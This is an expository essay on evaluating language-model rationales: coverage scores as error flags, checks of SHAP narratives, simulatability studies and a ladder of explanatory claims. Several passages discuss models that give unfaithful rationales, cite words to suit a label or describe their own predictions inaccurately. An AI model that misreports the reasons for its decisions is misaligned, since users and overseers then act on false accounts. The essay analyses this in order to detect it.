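Rationales for wrong answers mention more contradicting words, so the editor could recheck every item whose rationale mentions one. Patil's averages for AG News allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. With logistic regression as the reference model, contradiction coverage averaged 0.247 for wrong answers and 0.154 for correct ones, and 15.3 per cent of the answers were wrong.

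Suppose that every item has five contradicting words and that a rationale mentions each one independently of the others. The chance that it mentions at least one is then:

correct answers: 1 − (1 − 0.154)⁵ = 0.567

wrong answers: 1 − (1 − 0.247)⁵ = 0.758

Out of 1,000 items, 847 have correct answers and 153 have wrong ones. The flag would pick out 480 of the correct answers and 116 of the wrong ones, so the chance that a flagged answer is wrong is 116/596, or about 19.5 per cent. Stricter flags do better on this measure but miss more errors:

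| Contradicting words mentioned | Items flagged per 1,000 | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 596 | 19.5% | 76% |
| At least two | 201 | 27.5% | 36% |
| At least three | 40 | 39% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, because Patil reports only averages and the calculation assumes that mentions are independent. In practice, a rationale that mentions "wall" will usually mention "street" too. At the opposite extreme, where each rationale mentions either all five words or none, the chance of an error after a flag would be 22.5 per cent.

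Anyone who can compute this score can also use a simpler flag, because the classifier that supplies the word lists also predicts a label. The editor could recheck the items on which the classifier and the language model disagree, without reading any rationales. The comparable classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained was wrong on 10.4 per cent of the news items. If this classifier had the same error rate, and was never wrong on the same items as the language model, the two would disagree on 257 items per 1,000. The language model would be wrong on 153 of those, or about 60 per cent. Any overlap between their errors would raise this percentage, but the editor would find fewer of the language model's errors. Even with the greatest possible overlap, the editor would still find about a third of them.

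Disagreement is therefore a much better flag than the rationale on AG News. The classifier's labels are also more often correct than the language model's, so it is unclear why the editor would use the language model's labels at all.

The rationale flag is also weak where the language model is more accurate than the classifier, which is where rationales might be more useful. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on only 3.5 per cent of the film reviews. Under the same assumptions as before, a mention of at least one contradicting word would raise the chance of an error only to 4.6 per cent. With a classifier that was wrong on 12 per cent of the reviews, the language model would be at fault in about 23 per cent of the disagreements if the two never made the same error, and in 15 per cent if the classifier shared half of the language model's errors.

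In practice, the rationale is useful only if it adds information once the editor knows that the two models disagree. Patil doesn't test the score as an error detector or compare it with disagreement. The rationale probably adds little, because his formula defines contradicting words by the classifier's class, so high contradiction coverage is partly an indirect sign of disagreement. If a narrator mentioned words for and against its own label at fixed rates, its rationale would add nothing. A researcher could test this by predicting errors from disagreement and the classifier's confidence, then checking whether including coverage improves the predictions.

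### Checking a description of the reference model

A score against a reference model measures accuracy directly when the text is supposed to describe that model. This happens when a company makes decisions with a conventional model and asks a language model to put the first model's SHAP values into words. Any mismatch between the text and the SHAP table is then an error in the text.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested such descriptions on five data sets, covering students' exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the predictions. For each of 100 cases, a language model received the SHAP table and had to explain the four most important features in at most ten sentences. In a separate request, a language model extracted what the text claimed about each feature, and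 a simple program compared the claims with the table.

The program makes three comparisons. One of the texts, about a student's chance of passing, contained an error of each kind:

| Check | What it compares | Error in the text about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The order of importance | Going out and past failures are in the wrong order |
| Sign | Whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction | Weekend drinking raises the chance of passing instead of lowering it |
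| Value | The feature's value in this case | The figure for going out is 5 instead of 4 |

Each accuracy score is the share of features for which the claim is correct. With four features, this text would score 2/4 for rank, because a swap puts two features in the wrong place. It would score 3/4 for sign and 3/4 for value. If a text gives no exact value, the program counts the value as correct.

These checks are more informative than coverage, which would give the text the highest score for mentioning all four features. A sign check could also improve the scoring of ordinary rationales. For example, if a rationale reads "although the item mentions a satellite launch, its subject is a company's shares", a sign check would record that the writer treats the launch as evidence against Business, while coverage would only count the words.

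Before any corrections, the 100 texts had average accuracies of 0.900 for rank, 0.958 for sign and 0.990 for value, and 31 of them contained at least one error. This probably overstates the usual error rate, because He and Martens deliberately used the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. They then told the language model which features had errors and asked it to revise the texts. In the best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of revision reduced the number of texts with errors from 30 to 3. (The starting number was 30 instead of 31 because the extraction gave slightly different results when repeated.)

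Some of the improvement may come from clearer wording rather than fewer errors, since the same extraction step provided both the feedback and the final score. In one text, words like "slightly" and "minor" made the order of importance hard to extract, although the features were in the right order. The revised version called one feature the "second most impactful", which the extraction step parsed correctly.

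Two other results show that plausibility can conflict with accuracy. When He and Martens added a language model that suggested ways to make the texts more coherent, average rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860, and 28 texts still had errors after two revisions. Language models also sometimes followed common sense when it contradicted a SHAP value. In one case, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance that a student would pass, but the text described it as a disadvantage. A language model could easily make the same mistake with the LightGBM model in the loan study, in which a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment.

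The checks also miss some claims. One text said that a football team's 22 fouls had hurt its chances of an award, "likely reflecting a lack of discipline". The SHAP table has no information about discipline, but the comment would pass all three checks. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such texts can contain invented causes, and recommend fixed output formats and a verification step. Even a text that matches the table describes the model correctly only if the SHAP values do, which He and Martens assume. The model itself may also have learned something false about students.

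None of this applies when the language model explains its own predictions and the SHAP values come from another model. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes such a comparison, based on data on 2,364 cancer patients. The task was to predict who would stop taking their medication at home early. Researchers converted GPT-4o's stated reasons into importance scores and compared them with SHAP values from a conventional model. Both ranked body mass index and age highest, but GPT-4o gave more importance to earlier illnesses, and the conventional model gave more to drugs and medical procedures. The difference could mean that the models used different information or that GPT-4o described its own predictions inaccurately. The comparison can suggest factors to study next, but it can't show which explanation is right.

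### Helping people predict a model's answers

An explanation can also be useful to a person with a particular goal, such as predicting what the model will do next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this property utility and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation for this purpose. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations were the model's own words, and others reported the part of the passage that had influenced the answer most, according to an attribution method that changes the input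 and observes the effect. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
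| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A single influential word barely helped with prediction, but a whole sentence helped considerably. Showing users the words on a reference model's list may therefore be of little use, since even words chosen by testing the model itself did not help. Explanations written after the answer added little compared with reasoning written before it.

Only part of the large gains from reasoning comes from information about the particular model. When GPT-5-mini received Llama's reasoning but predicted the other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama. The reasoning can also contain the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had written in its reasoning that the passage didn't mention such an office, and GPT-5-mini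 then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

The predictor in this study was a language model, but explanations can also help people predict a model's answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that explanations made human participants more accurate and more confident in their predictions. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

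### Helping people check an answer

A reader deciding whether to accept an answer may have little use for predictions of the model's behaviour. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 208 crowdworkers. Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with a language model's verdict on whether the claim was true and its certainty as a percentage, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

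Participants saw one of three kinds of text: reasons for the verdict, reasons for the model's degree of certainty, or a plain restatement of both. They could all also click to read the two documents the model had based its verdict on. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the verdict was right, whether the model was certain, or whether they had seen an explanation.

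The design makes this result more convincing. In a pilot, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the model's output, so the researchers limited participants to five minutes per claim and asked about the verdict instead of the claim. Participants still preferred the documents. But every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse their decisions would have been without them.

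Participants found explanations helpful, particularly when the model was right or highly certain, but used the documents less often when they had an explanation. They returned to the documents when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This is sensible if readers can recognise a bad explanation, but that is hard when the explanation makes a wrong answer seem plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was incorrect. Displaying a high coverage score next to such an explanation could make the problem worse, because readers might take the score as a sign that the answer was right.

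For news labels, the text itself takes the place of the documents. An interface could show the editor the passages for and against each label, which uses the reference model's lists without grading the rationale. The study by Hong and Roth suggests showing whole sentences. Warren and colleagues also mention earlier work in which highlighting important words did little to help people judge whether a claim was true, so such an interface would need its own test.

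Whether a rationale needs to be faithful depends on what the reader does with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, not as an account of how the model decided. An editor given the rationale "the item reports a fall in a company's share price" can read the headline and judge whether that is a good reason for choosing Business. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". For example, a rejected loan applicant may be told that the reason was too much debt. If the model actually rejected the application because of the applicant's job history, paying off the debt won't change the decision.

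### A ladder of claims

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets out a way to match claims to evidence. The paper is about language models that account for human decisions, such as choices between gambles, but its distinctions also apply to accounts of a language model's own decisions. It separates three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

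| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the decision | Accurate predictions of new decisions |
| The model gives a coherent rationale for the decision | Judgements that the rationale is plausible, informative or consistent with theory |
| The model explains the decision | Evidence that the account identifies what produced the decision, which a mere rationalization would not provide |

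A coverage score is evidence about the second claim. High support coverage indicates that a rationale cites evidence that is in the text and predicts the label. This is more objective than a reader's impression that the rationale sounds right, but it is still a judgement about the quality of the reasons. The score can also suggest an explanation to test. Wang gives separate credit for proposing a possible mechanism, and a rationale that cites "shares" proposes that this word affected the label.

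Evidence for the third claim has to rule out weaker alternatives. Wang's list includes a system that writes reasons after being told the decision and one that repeats familiar textbook ideas. The first corresponds to the narrator that cites words to suit its label, and the second to the narrator that uses a fixed sentence for each label. Both narrators can produce the same kind of asymmetry as a faithful rationale, so the score does not rule them out.

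Wang's standard also requires a researcher to state exactly what the rationale is supposed to identify, such as the words in the headline that made the language model choose Business. The evidence has to suit that claim, so the researcher would need to change those words and observe the label. Any conclusion would apply only to the model, prompts and kind of text in the experiment.

It is reasonable to start by assuming that coverage is some evidence that a rationale is true. A model that labels 85 to 97 per cent of texts correctly must usually be responding to something that predicts the label, and the words on the reference model's list are natural candidates. A rationale that cites them would then be more likely to be true than one that cites unrelated words. But a text usually contains many clues to its label, and the model may have used others. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as accurate on the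 news items without their strongest supporting words.

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence for a generous reading. They found that rationales help other models predict a model's behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion held when they changed the predictors, the prompts and the method of choosing similar cases. This gives people who have to rely on a model a reason to read its rationales.

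Others point out that people also invent reasons for their choices, so it may be unfair to demand more of a language model. Wang replies that psychologists also treat people's reports as data that need checking. A third view is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. Wang accepts this for explanations addressed to users, but distinguishes it from the claim that the rationale identifies the decision's cause.

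Mayne and colleagues' results give some support for trusting rationales, but don't show that coverage identifies the trustworthy ones. A researcher could test this by scoring each rationale's coverage and checking whether higher-scoring rationales improve predictions more. The comparison would need a control in which a second model writes a rationale for the same label, because a rationale full of predictive words might help just by describing the text well.
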